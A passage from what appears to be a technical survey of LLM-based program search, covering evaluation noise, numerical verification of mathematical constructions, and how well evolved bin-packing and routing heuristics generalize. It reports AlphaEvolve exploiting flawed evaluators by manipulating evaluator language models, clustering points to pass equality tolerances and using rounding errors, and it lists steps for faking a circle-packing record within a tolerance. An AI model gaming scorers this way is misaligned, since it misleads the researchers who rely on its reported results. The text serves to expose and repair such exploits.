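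Gains in long games can also be much larger than the noise. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), one evolved harness scored 53.6 in its first evaluation on 20 held-out games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, up from 20.4 before evolution. Over ten evaluations of the evolved harness, with no changes between them, the standard deviation was 4.0 points and every score was above 20.4.

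Wang and colleagues' harness scaling also worked well on ARC-AGI-3. With the same budget of game actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 with harness scaling and 43.3 with sequential refinement, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 and 21.1. Each harness was meant to adapt to one particular game, so these scores are little evidence of how it would do on another.

When a harness has to work on other tasks, the search can be more cautious. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) first scores the unchanged harness repeatedly to measure the noise. It then rejects candidates that fall below the best score so far by more than this noise, and requires larger gains from candidates that cost more to run. A language model also screens out edits that contain benchmark-specific answers or rules.

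On the legal tasks used for the search, RRSI gained only 1.1 points, less than any of the four earlier methods. On three other benchmarks of office work, its average rose from 39.7 to 43.6, while the earlier methods' changes ranged from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 0.9. The evidence from coding is weaker. A harness evolved on Terminal-Bench gained 6.0 points there but only 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, less than the smallest run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on that benchmark.

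## Scoring mathematical constructions without rewarding numerical errors

Noise can make a scaffold look better than it is, but a correctly checked mathematical construction deserves whatever score it gets. If a search for ways to fit 26 circles in a square stumbles on a good arrangement, the arrangement is as good as if someone had planned it. It also doesn't matter that the arrangement is useless for 27 circles, because the problem only asks about 26. (Searches for a general formula can still overfit. AlphaEvolve's program for a tiling puzzle, scored only on grids whose size was a perfect square, was unreliable at other sizes.)

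For a single fixed object, then, the main worry is that the search will exploit flaws in the evaluator. Mathematician Terence Tao's blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as extremely good at finding such exploits. Tao, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and Wagner had tested it on 67 problems. In a few experiments it manipulated language models inside the evaluator, but ordinary rounding errors also gave it plenty to exploit.

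### From an object to a score

An evolved program returns the object it found as a list of numbers. For the circle packing, the list contains 78 numbers, with two coordinates and a radius for each of the 26 circles. If the numbers describe a valid packing, the score is the sum of the radii.

Evaluators score invalid objects in different ways. When Georgiev and colleagues packed small squares into a larger one, any packing with an overlap scored minus infinity. In another problem, the goal was to find a large set of whole numbers up to N in which every pair satisfies a certain condition. The score was the size of the set divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the condition. The first term is never more than 1, so only a valid set can score above zero.

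The evaluator can also measure how far an object is from being valid. Georgiev and colleagues did this when searching for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 that all touch one another. Two such cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so the evaluator added up (2 − distance)² over all pairs, and the search minimized this total, with a target of zero. A count of touching pairs would have been simpler but would have given the search little guidance, because it stays the same when two cylinders move closer without touching. The continuous score was faster and more successful. However, only a total of exactly zero solves the problem, and ordinary computer arithmetic can't reliably distinguish zero from a very small positive total.

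### Degenerate shapes

Computers normally store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. Two distances that are equal in theory may therefore differ in the last digits, so a verifier that tests for equality has to accept small differences. A search can exploit this tolerance by making the differences small in unintended ways.

One of Paul Erdős's problems asks whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. According to Tao, the first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in almost the same place, so the distances to them were indistinguishable.

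The repaired evaluator scales every polygon to a diameter of 1. For each vertex, it finds the four most similar distances, measures how far they are from their mean, and divides this error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. The square is probably necessary. Suppose four points lie δ apart in a row perpendicular to the line from a distant vertex. By Pythagoras' theorem, their distances from that vertex differ by only about δ², or 10⁻¹² if δ is 10⁻⁶. Dividing by δ would leave an error of about 10⁻⁶, which shrinks as the points move together, while dividing by δ² leaves an error of roughly 1 however close they are. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex is equidistant from four.

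The cylinder search had a similar weakness when two axes were almost parallel. The distance between two lines is

|w · (u × v)| / |u × v|

where u and v are the directions of the lines and w connects a point on one to a point on the other. For nearly parallel lines, u × v is close to zero, so the formula divides one tiny number by another and rounding errors can dominate the result. The closest points may also be extremely far away. Georgiev and colleagues therefore checked that all the contacts occurred inside a cube with sides of length 100.

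For seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve then reached a total of about 10⁻²³, which puts every distance within roughly 3 × 10⁻¹² of 2. This is not a proof, but other mathematicians had already proved that seven such cylinders exist, and similar methods could turn AlphaEvolve's solution into a proof too. For eight cylinders, the total never fell below 0.003. That failure is probably genuine, because eight cylinders have 26 adjustable numbers to satisfy 28 contacts, whereas seven have 22 for 21 contacts.

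The "happy ending" problem of Erdős and Szekeres is about points in the plane, no three of them on a line. It asks how many points guarantee that some k of them form a convex polygon. AlphaEvolve looked for 2^(k−2) + 1 points without a convex k-sided polygon, which would have improved the known lower bound. A program can test convexity from the sign of

(x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) − (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)

for each set of three points. The sign shows whether a path through the three points turns left or right. If they lie almost on a line, the value is close to zero and a rounding error can flip the sign. The evaluator therefore gave minus infinity to any configuration in which two points were too close together or three points formed too small a triangle. For k = 8, AlphaEvolve found 65 points with just one convex octagon, so a single wrong sign might have been enough to produce a false record.

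This repair also rules out valid configurations with very thin triangles, so the failed search provides little evidence about them. A problem about how many times a set of points and a set of lines can meet required a similar compromise. Floating-point arithmetic can't establish that a point lies exactly on a line, so Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This restriction makes the check exact but excludes some arrangements of points and lines.

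### Conditions that must hold everywhere

Some constraints apply at infinitely many points, and a verifier can test only some of them. Georgiev and colleagues mention functions that must be positive everywhere. As an invented example, suppose the goal is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible integral. The verifier checks the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere else and its integral is −1/2, below the true minimum of 0. A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because a faster wave can be zero at all of the new points too.

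A bound on the slope solves this problem. If the function never rises or falls faster than L, and the checked points are h apart, then between them it can dip at most Lh/2 below the lower of the two neighbouring values. A verifier can therefore prove that the function is never negative by requiring a value of at least Lh/2 at every checked point. In the example, L is 10π, or about 31, so the checked values would have to be at least 1.6, and a value of zero would fail. However, the verifier also rejects valid functions that come close to zero, unless it uses a very fine grid.

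Tao recommends this kind of worst-case scoring in general. For example, when an evaluator approximates an integral with a finite sum, AlphaEvolve could choose the number and spacing of the points itself, provided that the score accounted for the largest error this could cause.

The moving sofa problem needed the most careful treatment. It asks for the largest shape that can slide around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a sequence of shifts and rotations. The evaluator then found the largest sofa that could follow it by starting with one that filled the whole corridor and cutting away every part that would leave the corridor along the way. If the evaluator checked only the listed positions, the sofa could pass through a wall while moving from one to the next.

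The repaired score counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed in the corridor at all times. Bounding the sofa's movement between checked positions can prove this. If the sofa shifts by at most d and turns by at most θ (in radians) between two checked positions, a point within distance R of the turning centre moves by at most d + Rθ. If that point starts further than this from every wall, it can't cross a wall before the next checked position.

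With conservative scoring, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the area of Joseph Gerver's sofa, which Jineon Baek recently proved optimal. Georgiev and colleagues also tried a three-dimensional version, in which the sofa has to turn two corners in different planes. They represented the sofa as a cloud of points, used very small steps, and counted only the small cells that certainly remained inside. This proved that AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, which is less than 2% below their best estimate of 1.84. They estimate the volumes of the two earlier candidates at 1.74 and 1.77, so the new sofa is larger even by its conservative score.

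### What a tolerance is worth in circle packing

The 26-circle problem has become a standard test for program search, but systems verify solutions with different tolerances. AlphaEvolve's verifier has a tolerance of zero, so it rejects a packing if the computed distance between two centres is even slightly less than the sum of the two radii. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *ThetaEvolve* that OpenEvolve lets circles overlap or extend outside the square by up to 10⁻⁶. Lange and colleagues used a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ for ShinkaEvolve.

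There is a good reason to have a tolerance. The best known packing has 78 contacts, and at each of them a rounding error could look like an overlap. The trouble is that the sum of the radii also rewards real overlaps. Here is how a program could exploit a tolerance of 10⁻⁶:

1. Take any strictly valid packing.
2. Increase every radius by 5 × 10⁻⁷.
3. Circles that used to touch now overlap by 10⁻⁶, and circles that touched a wall stick out by 5 × 10⁻⁷. The verifier accepts both.
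4. The sum of the radii has risen by 26 × 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

Using the rest of the tolerance at the walls, by spreading the circles out slightly, would raise the gain to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Whether that matters depends on the gaps between records:

| Packing | Tolerance | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 0 | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 10⁻⁷ | 2.635983283 |
| Best known packing, checked exactly | 0 | 2.635983085 |

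*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the last packing, which agrees with the entry in Packomania, an online table of packing records.

ShinkaEvolve's packing beats AlphaEvolve's by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. This is about nine times what tiny overlaps can add with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and about ninety times what they can add with ShinkaEvolve's own tolerance, so the improvement is real. But ShinkaEvolve's packing beats the exactly checked packing by only 2 × 10⁻⁷. Overlaps within its tolerance can add 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, more than six times as much, so they could account for the whole lead.

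A tolerance is riskier when the target has many decimals. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source search system, includes a prompt that sets a target sum above 2.6358627564136983, AlphaEvolve's full result. Under OpenEvolve's rules, a program could reproduce AlphaEvolve's packing, enlarge the circles and score 2.635876, which would look like a new record.

Shrinking every radius by the full tolerance is guaranteed to remove all violations, because it widens the gap between each pair of circles by twice the tolerance and the gap between each circle and the walls by the tolerance. With 26 circles and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, this lowers the sum of the radii by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Wang, Su and colleagues used this argument for their own packing, which has a sum of 2.63598308. After shrinking, at least 2.635957 remains, which is still clearly better than AlphaEvolve's result. For ShinkaEvolve,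 the reduction is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves about 2.6359807. That also beats AlphaEvolve but is now slightly below the exactly checked packing. Subtracting only the largest violation found would lower the sum by less.

Differences this small are also easy to misreport. *ThetaEvolve* lists ShinkaEvolve's sum as 2.63598283, apparently omitting a 3, which ranks ThetaEvolve's packing first. With the 3 restored, ShinkaEvolve's sum is larger by 2 × 10⁻⁷, although the two searches used different tolerances. ThetaEvolve's sum matches Agarwal's in every printed digit, so those two systems probably found essentially the same packing.

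### Exact arithmetic, intervals and formal proof

Even with a tolerance of zero, a verifier that uses floating-point arithmetic doesn't prove that a construction is valid. AlphaEvolve's verifier computes each distance with a square root, and rounding could hide an overlap of around 10⁻¹⁶. That is far too small to affect any ranking, but a mathematical record should be strictly valid.

For a packing, exact rational arithmetic is enough. Agarwal lists the coordinates and radii with 50 decimals and treats each number as an exact fraction. Squaring the distances removes the square roots, so two circles don't overlap if

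(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² − (r₁ + r₂)² ≥ 0

A program can check the packing in whole numbers, without rounding. There are 429 inequalities, one for each of the 325 pairs of circles and four for each of the 26 circles to keep it inside the walls, and the packing satisfies all of them. The check takes very little computation, so there is no reason to publish a packing without it.

Fractions can't represent π, most square roots or most logarithms exactly. *Interval arithmetic* handles these by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every step. Suppose two circles have centres √2 apart and radii that add up to 1.414. Since √2 lies between 1.4142 and 1.4143, the gap between the circles lies between 0.0002 and 0.0003. The lower bound is positive, which proves that the circles don't overlap. If zero had been between the bounds,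 the check would have been inconclusive and would have needed more digits.

Area gives a simple upper limit on the sum of the radii in a packing of 26 circles. The circles' areas add up to at most 1, so their squared radii add up to at most 1/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the radii is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. Agarwal lowers this limit to 2.7169 using a list of numerical inequalities that a program verifies with interval arithmetic. The best known packing is 0.081 below the new limit, so a better one may exist. The limit also helps catch exploits, because any score above 2.7169 must come from a faulty evaluator. However, a false gain of 10⁻⁵ over the best known packing would still be below the limit.

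Exact fractions and safe rounding also work on a much larger scale. The *matrix multiplication exponent* ω is the smallest exponent that any method can approach when the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices is written as a power of n. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They used an earlier theorem that turns the question into an optimization problem, in which any parameters that meet the constraints prove a bound on ω. Their version has about 7 million parameters. A new optimization program provided about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve provided the rest by rewriting that program.

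The program worked in floating-point arithmetic, so its solution might have missed a constraint by a tiny amount. To rule this out, Dupont and colleagues rounded the parameters to fractions and recomputed everything exactly. They replaced every logarithm with a fraction that was slightly wrong in the safe direction. The main constraint has the form

E + M·Ω ≥ 8 log₂ 7

where Ω is the bound to be proved, and E and M depend on the parameters. The value of log₂ 7 is 2.80735492…, so a safe check would use a slightly larger fraction, such as 2.807355. Logarithms that increase the left side have to be rounded down. If the constraint still holds, it also holds for the true values.

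One part of E has no formula. It is the largest entropy (a measure of spread) among all probability distributions that share certain totals, and a larger value makes the constraint harder to meet. An optimizer can find a distribution whose entropy is close to this maximum, but using that entropy would understate the maximum. Dupont and colleagues proved that the true maximum exceeds the entropy found by at most 2ε, where ε is an error that a program can compute. Using this upper limit ensures that the estimate doesn't make the check too lenient.

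In *Cross-Shift Analysis for Unrelated-Machine Weighted Completion Time*, Tong and Xu (2026) combine the two methods in a proof about scheduling jobs on machines. They check their list of fractions exactly and use interval arithmetic for the inequalities that must hold over a continuous range.

These checks can cover only finitely many cases, so a construction meant to work for every size needs a proof. AlphaEvolve found several such constructions for *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. The sets lie in a finite space where each point has three coordinates, all remainders after division by a prime p. One construction uses at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Confirming the count by program for some primes does not prove the formula for the rest.

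Georgiev and colleagues had Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, write proofs for such constructions, and compared its formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they also used AlphaProof to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. In 2025 this worked only for fairly elementary proofs. The four-dimensional construction involved elliptic curves, which were too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula for its size to compare with the computed numbers. The mathematicians checked that proof by hand.

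Exact arithmetic does not reveal whether an evaluator encodes the wrong problem. Wang, Su and colleagues corrected several typing errors in the published AlphaEvolve evaluator for the third autocorrelation inequality. The errors had changed the mathematical problem, so the team's corrected bounds are not comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

### How many of the records are real

Despite the exploits, AlphaEvolve has produced many valid results. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems, equalled it for 36, and fell short on the remaining eight. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed only a day or two for each.

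Several of the improvements concern whole numbers, so rounding errors cannot affect them. One problem asks for as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but failed to find them in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days, and anyone can check the result by comparing squared distances, which are whole numbers. It also improved a bound related to routing in ring-shaped networks from 1.1 to 1.119. The evaluator for that problem checked all 2¹⁵ possible assignments, so there were no unchecked cases to exploit.

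A valid record still doesn't show that a sophisticated search was necessary to find it. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. One of them was the random sampling they also used for scaffolds. The other, *sequential conditioned sampling*, writes 20 programs, shows the model three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully, and repeats this for ten generations before starting again. It shows the model their scores but doesn't favour the programs with the best ones. Four of the nine problems give an idea of the results:

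| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of radii of 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Smallest triangle formed by 11 points (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

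Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues counted results as equal if they differed by less than about one part in 100,000. For the circles, that is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the gain from a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The comparison is rough, because their budget allowed only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, and repeated runs may differ. On the circles, ShinkaEvolve found its record packing in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. The hints weren't helpful in general, since both simple methods did worse with them.

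The choice of what to search over made a larger difference. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function in terms of frequencies. Each is never negative beyond some distance from zero, and the problem is to make the product of the two distances as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with a function built from four polynomials. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521 by adjusting the weights of the same four polynomials.

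Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials, and every method they tested reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This improvement is about twenty times as large as the one from searching within the old formulation. They also had to rescale the polynomials, because the original leading coefficient doubles with each degree and reaches 2²⁸, or about 268 million, for the eighth polynomial, which made the calculations unstable. Using more than eight polynomials would probably improve the bound further, but the numerical problems returned when they tried.

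The reverse experiment had a similar result. When Gideoni and colleagues limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods found a packing with a sum of 2.514. The search method hardly mattered in these cases because every method could reach the best result that the formulation allowed. The spheres in 11 dimensions are a counterexample, since none of the $20 searches came close to the 593 found by AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. Improving the formulation therefore seems most worthwhile once several different searches have stopped at the same value.

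## Testing evolved heuristics beyond their benchmark

Unlike a packing of 26 circles, which only has to be right once, a *heuristic* (a quick rule for making decisions when the best answer is too hard to find) has to work on problems that nobody has seen yet.

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go straight into a bin of fixed capacity. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A heuristic for this can be a *priority function*, which scores each bin based on the size of the new item and the free space in every bin. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and a construction heuristic builds the trip by picking one city at a time until none is left.

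Language models can write heuristics as short Python functions. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which evolves only the code. EoH (Evolution of Heuristics, 2024) also keeps a plain-language description of each heuristic, and the language model varies both. ReEvo, from the same year, adds separate model calls to review earlier heuristics and write advice for the next ones. In all three, the evaluator runs each heuristic on a fixed set of sample problems, or *instances*, and averages the results.

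If a search uses too few instances, a rule may score best because it suits those few, like the prompt that suited 16 messages. Even a rule found using many instances may fail if they all come from one distribution and the user's problems come from another.

### FunSearch's rule for bin packing

The usual rule to beat is *best fit*, which puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FunSearch evolved a rival for bins of capacity 150 and whole-number item sizes drawn evenly from 20 to 100, using 20 instances of 120 items each. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what its eleven if-statements do:

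1. If the item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, the rule uses that bin, and prefers the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise it uses the first bin where more than 21 units would stay free. An empty bin always qualifies.

FunSearch's rule never leaves between 8 and 21 units free. This makes sense because no item is smaller than 20, so a bin with 15 units left can't hold another. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 units free and another has 110. Best fit puts it in the first bin and wastes 15 units. FunSearch's rule puts it in the second and keeps the first open for a later item, such as one between 68 and 75. About one item in ten is that size, so one will probably arrive soon if many items remain.

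On 1,000 random sequences of 500 items, the rule used about 2% fewer bins than best fit. On sequences of fewer than 90 items, it used more bins than best fit on average, presumably because the sequence ends while some of the bins it has kept open are still half empty.

FunSearch evolved a second rule on five instances of 5,000 items, with bins of capacity 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which here looks like a slightly lopsided bell curve. This rule is much harder to read because one line subtracts the score of the neighbouring bin from each bin's score, so Herrmann and Pallez had to compare its choices with those of a simpler heuristic, item by item. Roughly, the evolved rule fills a bin exactly if it can, otherwise uses the emptiest open bin that would keep more than about 20 units free, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 isn't in the code. The threshold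 works for the same reason as before, since only 1 − exp(−(20/45)³), or about 8%, of these items are smaller than 20.

### New instances of the same kind

Both rules do well on new instances from the distributions used to evolve them. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) reports each rule's excess, the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound of total item size divided by bin capacity. On the even distribution, FunSearch's rule had an excess of 5.3% with 120 items and 2.5% with 1,000, against 5.8% and 4.9% for best fit. On Weibull instances of 10,000 items, the second rule had an excess of 0.4% and best fit 4.0%. Five training instances were apparently enough to produce a second rule that also works on sequences twice as long as those in training.

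The number of instances is a poor measure of how much evidence they provide. Five Weibull instances of 5,000 items fill about 10,000 bins, and at that length the second rule uses roughly 350 fewer bins than best fit, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Five instances of 120 items from the even distribution fill about 240 bins, and there the first rule saves only one bin.

Sim and colleagues used irace, an automatic tuning program, to tune the numbers in the evolved rules on five new instances from each rule's own distribution. The Weibull rule hardly changed. The tuned version of the first rule was worse on every test set, and with 1,000 items its excess rose from 2.5% to 5.2%, slightly above best fit's. If the tuning instances had 120 items each, like the original ones, irace was choosing between settings based on a difference of one or two bins.

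With more data, the scores do not get much worse on new instances. In *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary FunSearch-style search with EvoTune, which also trains the proposer on the scores. They selected programs on 20 bin-packing instances of 500 items and 200 travelling salesman instances, then tested them on new instances from the same distributions. For the salesman problem, the 50 best programs had an average gap to the optimal route of 2.50 to 2.58% on the selection set and 2.53 to 2.61% on the test set, across both methods and three proposers. For bin packing, the test gaps were smaller than the selection gaps.

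This is good evidence against severe overfitting, though slight overfitting is still possible. The bin-packing gap also shrank when Surina and colleagues only shuffled the items in the selection set, so the original order was probably hard. They may also have picked the 50 best programs separately on each set, which would inflate the test scores too.

### When the item sizes change

FunSearch's first rule depends on there being no small items. If every item had size 10, best fit would put 15 into each bin. FunSearch's rule would stop using a bin once only 30 units were free, because another item would leave 20, so it would put only 12 items in each bin and need 25% more bins.

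Even a change of units should eliminate the advantage of FunSearch's rule. Multiplying the capacity and all the item sizes by ten leaves the problem unchanged, and best fit makes the same choices as before. But FunSearch's rule still uses the thresholds 7 and 21, so it now avoids leaving 10 or 20 units of space, which would be excellent fits, and otherwise mostly takes the first bin with room.

Sim and colleagues tested five evolved rules and five classical ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit had the lowest average excess, at 5.85%, and won or tied on ten datasets. FunSearch's first rule came second, though it was not the sole winner on any dataset. It probably generalized so well because many of the datasets have bin capacities in the thousands, where the rule's thresholds make little difference and it behaves almost like *first fit*, the classical rule that puts each item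 in the first bin with room.

FunSearch's Weibull rule had an average excess of 113%, almost 20 times best fit's, and was the worst of the ten on every dataset, including one of Weibull instances with different parameters. The best rule on that dataset was evolved by a version of EoH that searches only over code. This rule had always done worse than the full method's rule in EoH's original tests, but it did better across the 12 datasets.

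To find out where each rule works, Sim and colleagues also evolved instances on which one rule beat all the others, with item sizes again between 20 and 100. They then tested each rule on the 800 instances that other rules had won. Another FunSearch rule, evolved for the same range of sizes, came within 1% of the winner on 28% of these, compared with 12% for best fit. On the independent datasets, the FunSearch rule came that close on 27% of instances and best fit on 40%. Testing only on deliberately difficult orderings of familiar item sizes would therefore have favored the FunSearch rule, even though best fit did better on the independent datasets.

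A rule that works on only one distribution can still be useful to someone whose items follow that distribution, but it has to beat a simple rule tuned by hand to the same items. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a simple rule with two thresholds, a and b. It puts an item into the tightest bin that would have at most a units left. If there is none, it uses a bin that would have at least b units left, or failing that, a new bin. With a = 5 and b = 24, the rule used 0.7% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the uniform distribution. With a = 1 and b = 21, it beat FunSearch's Weibull rule by 0.1%.

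The thresholds need retuning for each distribution, but this takes minutes on a laptop, whereas Sim and colleagues estimate that one FunSearch experiment costs $800 to $1,400. Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them. Like FunSearch's heuristic, their rule is weak when there are few items.

### Other lengths and capacities

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, took the rules that earlier papers had published for Weibull items and tested them on sequences of different lengths and bins of different capacities. They also ran the same search methods again on 128 instances with 200 to 2,000 items and a capacity of 100. The table shows the percentage of bins beyond the lower bound:

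| Rule | 200–500 items, capacity 100 | 1,000–2,000 items, capacity 100 | 1,000 items, capacity 500 | 10,000 items, capacity 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| FunSearch, published | 25.1 | 13.3 | 61.7 | 1.2 |
| EoH, published | 12.2 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| ReEvo, published | 8.8 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| FunSearch, new search | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| EoH, new search | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
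| ReEvo, new search | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The published rules beat best fit on very long sequences and lose on short ones, as Herrmann and Pallez's explanation predicts. With 1,000 items and a capacity of 500, an instance needs only about 81 bins, so an excess of 1.2% is a single bin and leaves almost no room for improvement. FunSearch's published rule wastes about 50 bins.

Training on varied instances removed the failures but also most of the gains. The new rules perform close to best fit everywhere, and on the longest sequences EoH's new rule has four times the excess of its published one. The gains were probably lost because short instances have the largest percentage excess, so they weigh most in the average that the search optimizes.

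### Evolving a set of heuristics

Liu and colleagues' answer to this trade-off is to evolve ten heuristics that complement each other. For a set of heuristics H and m instances, their method, EoH-S, minimizes

F(H) = (1/m) · Σ min f_i(h), summed over the instances i, with the minimum over the heuristics h in H

where f_i(h) is the gap of heuristic h on instance i. Suppose heuristic A has a gap of 2% on short instances and 10% on long ones, B has the reverse, and C has 5% on both. An ordinary search keeps C because its average is the lowest. As a pair, A and B score 2%. EoH-S builds its set greedily, starting with the heuristic that has the best average and then repeatedly adding the one that lowers F the most.

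EoH-S produces a set of ten heuristics, so a fair test compares it with the ten best from another search, because the best of ten will nearly always beat a single one. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on travelling salesman maps, training on clustered cities, up to 200 per map, and testing on evenly scattered ones. On 500-city maps, the best of EoH-S's ten tours was on average 11.1% longer than a near-optimal tour, compared with 15.7% for FunSearch's ten, 17.0% for ReEvo's ten and 22.1% for ReEvo's single best heuristic. On TSPLIB, a public collection of maps, the best tours were 9.3% longer than near-optimal for EoH-S's ten and 16.5% longer for ReEvo's ten.

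For routes, a user can run all ten heuristics and keep the shortest tour, which takes ten times the computation. Online bin packing doesn't allow this, because each item has to go into a bin before the next one arrives. EoH-S's excess of 0.1% on the longest sequences therefore assumes that the user already knows which of the ten rules to use. The gains were also small on some public bin-packing datasets, with an excess of 15.2% instead of 15.3% on one and 14.1% instead of 14.2% on another. *EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea by also training the proposer during the search, and reports that its sets of heuristics generalize across problem sizes.

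### Public benchmarks can change the ranking

A search method can look good on random instances and bad on public ones, or the reverse. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, compared three established methods with their own, which has a model revise one heuristic over and over with a summary of earlier attempts. The table shows how much longer the tours were than the reference tours, in percent, with GPT-4.1-nano as the proposer:

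| Method | Random maps, 50–200 cities | TSPLIB, 15 maps |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| EoH | 13.1 | 11.4 |
| FunSearch | 13.9 | 21.6 |
| ReEvo | 15.9 | 11.3 |

FunSearch was close to the leaders on random maps, but its gap on TSPLIB was about twice the other methods'. ReEvo was last on random maps and second on TSPLIB. Map size seems to be part of the problem for FunSearch, whose heuristic had an average gap of 16.5% on the seven TSPLIB maps with up to 150 cities and 26.0% on the eight larger ones. SimpleEvol's heuristic averaged 10.1% and 10.4% on the same two groups. On the smallest map, with 51 cities, FunSearch's heuristic was the best of the four.

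The random-map figures are averages over three searches per method, but the TSPLIB figures cover only each method's best heuristic, so another set of searches could produce a different ranking of the methods. The TSPLIB figures still show that a heuristic's respectable score on random maps of up to 200 cities is a poor guide to its performance on larger maps.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in flow-shop scheduling, where jobs pass through a series of machines and the last job should finish as early as possible. Stronger models proposed slightly better heuristics for randomly generated instances, but their heuristics did worse on the standard Taillard benchmark. They suggest that stronger models exploit more regularities in the random instances. The evidence is limited, since one of the ten models accounts for more than half of the downward slope in the FunSearch runs. That model's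 average gap on the Taillard instances was 1.35%, while the other nine were all below 0.5%.

### The olympiad tiling

A heuristic can also fail to generalize when there is no noise, as AlphaEvolve's program for the tiling puzzle did. The puzzle, Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. *ComBench* (2026), a collection of olympiad problems, gives the answer as 2112. For any side length n that is a perfect square, the number is n + 2√n − 3, and 2025 is 45².

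Georgiev and colleagues wanted a program that would construct tilings for any n but scored it only on perfect squares. Its tilings were optimal for those sizes and erratic for the rest. *ComBench* notes that the solution is more complicated when n isn't a perfect square. The evaluator had therefore tested only the easy cases, and adding more perfect squares wouldn't have helped.

In this and other searches for general programs, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve its earlier best solutions only for small n. They found that programs generalized better this way than with more data, and they suspect that the restriction leads to more fundamental ideas. Their evidence comes from using the system, and the restriction clearly wasn't enough in the tiling problem. The restriction applies only to what the proposer is given, so the evaluator can still score many sizes. In the search for Kakeya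 sets, for example, each construction's score was an average over many large primes. Georgiev and colleagues also report better results when one search covers a family of related problems, such as different numbers of points in different dimensions.

### Choosing the test instances

The failures above suggest a procedure, which costs little because most of these heuristics run quickly.

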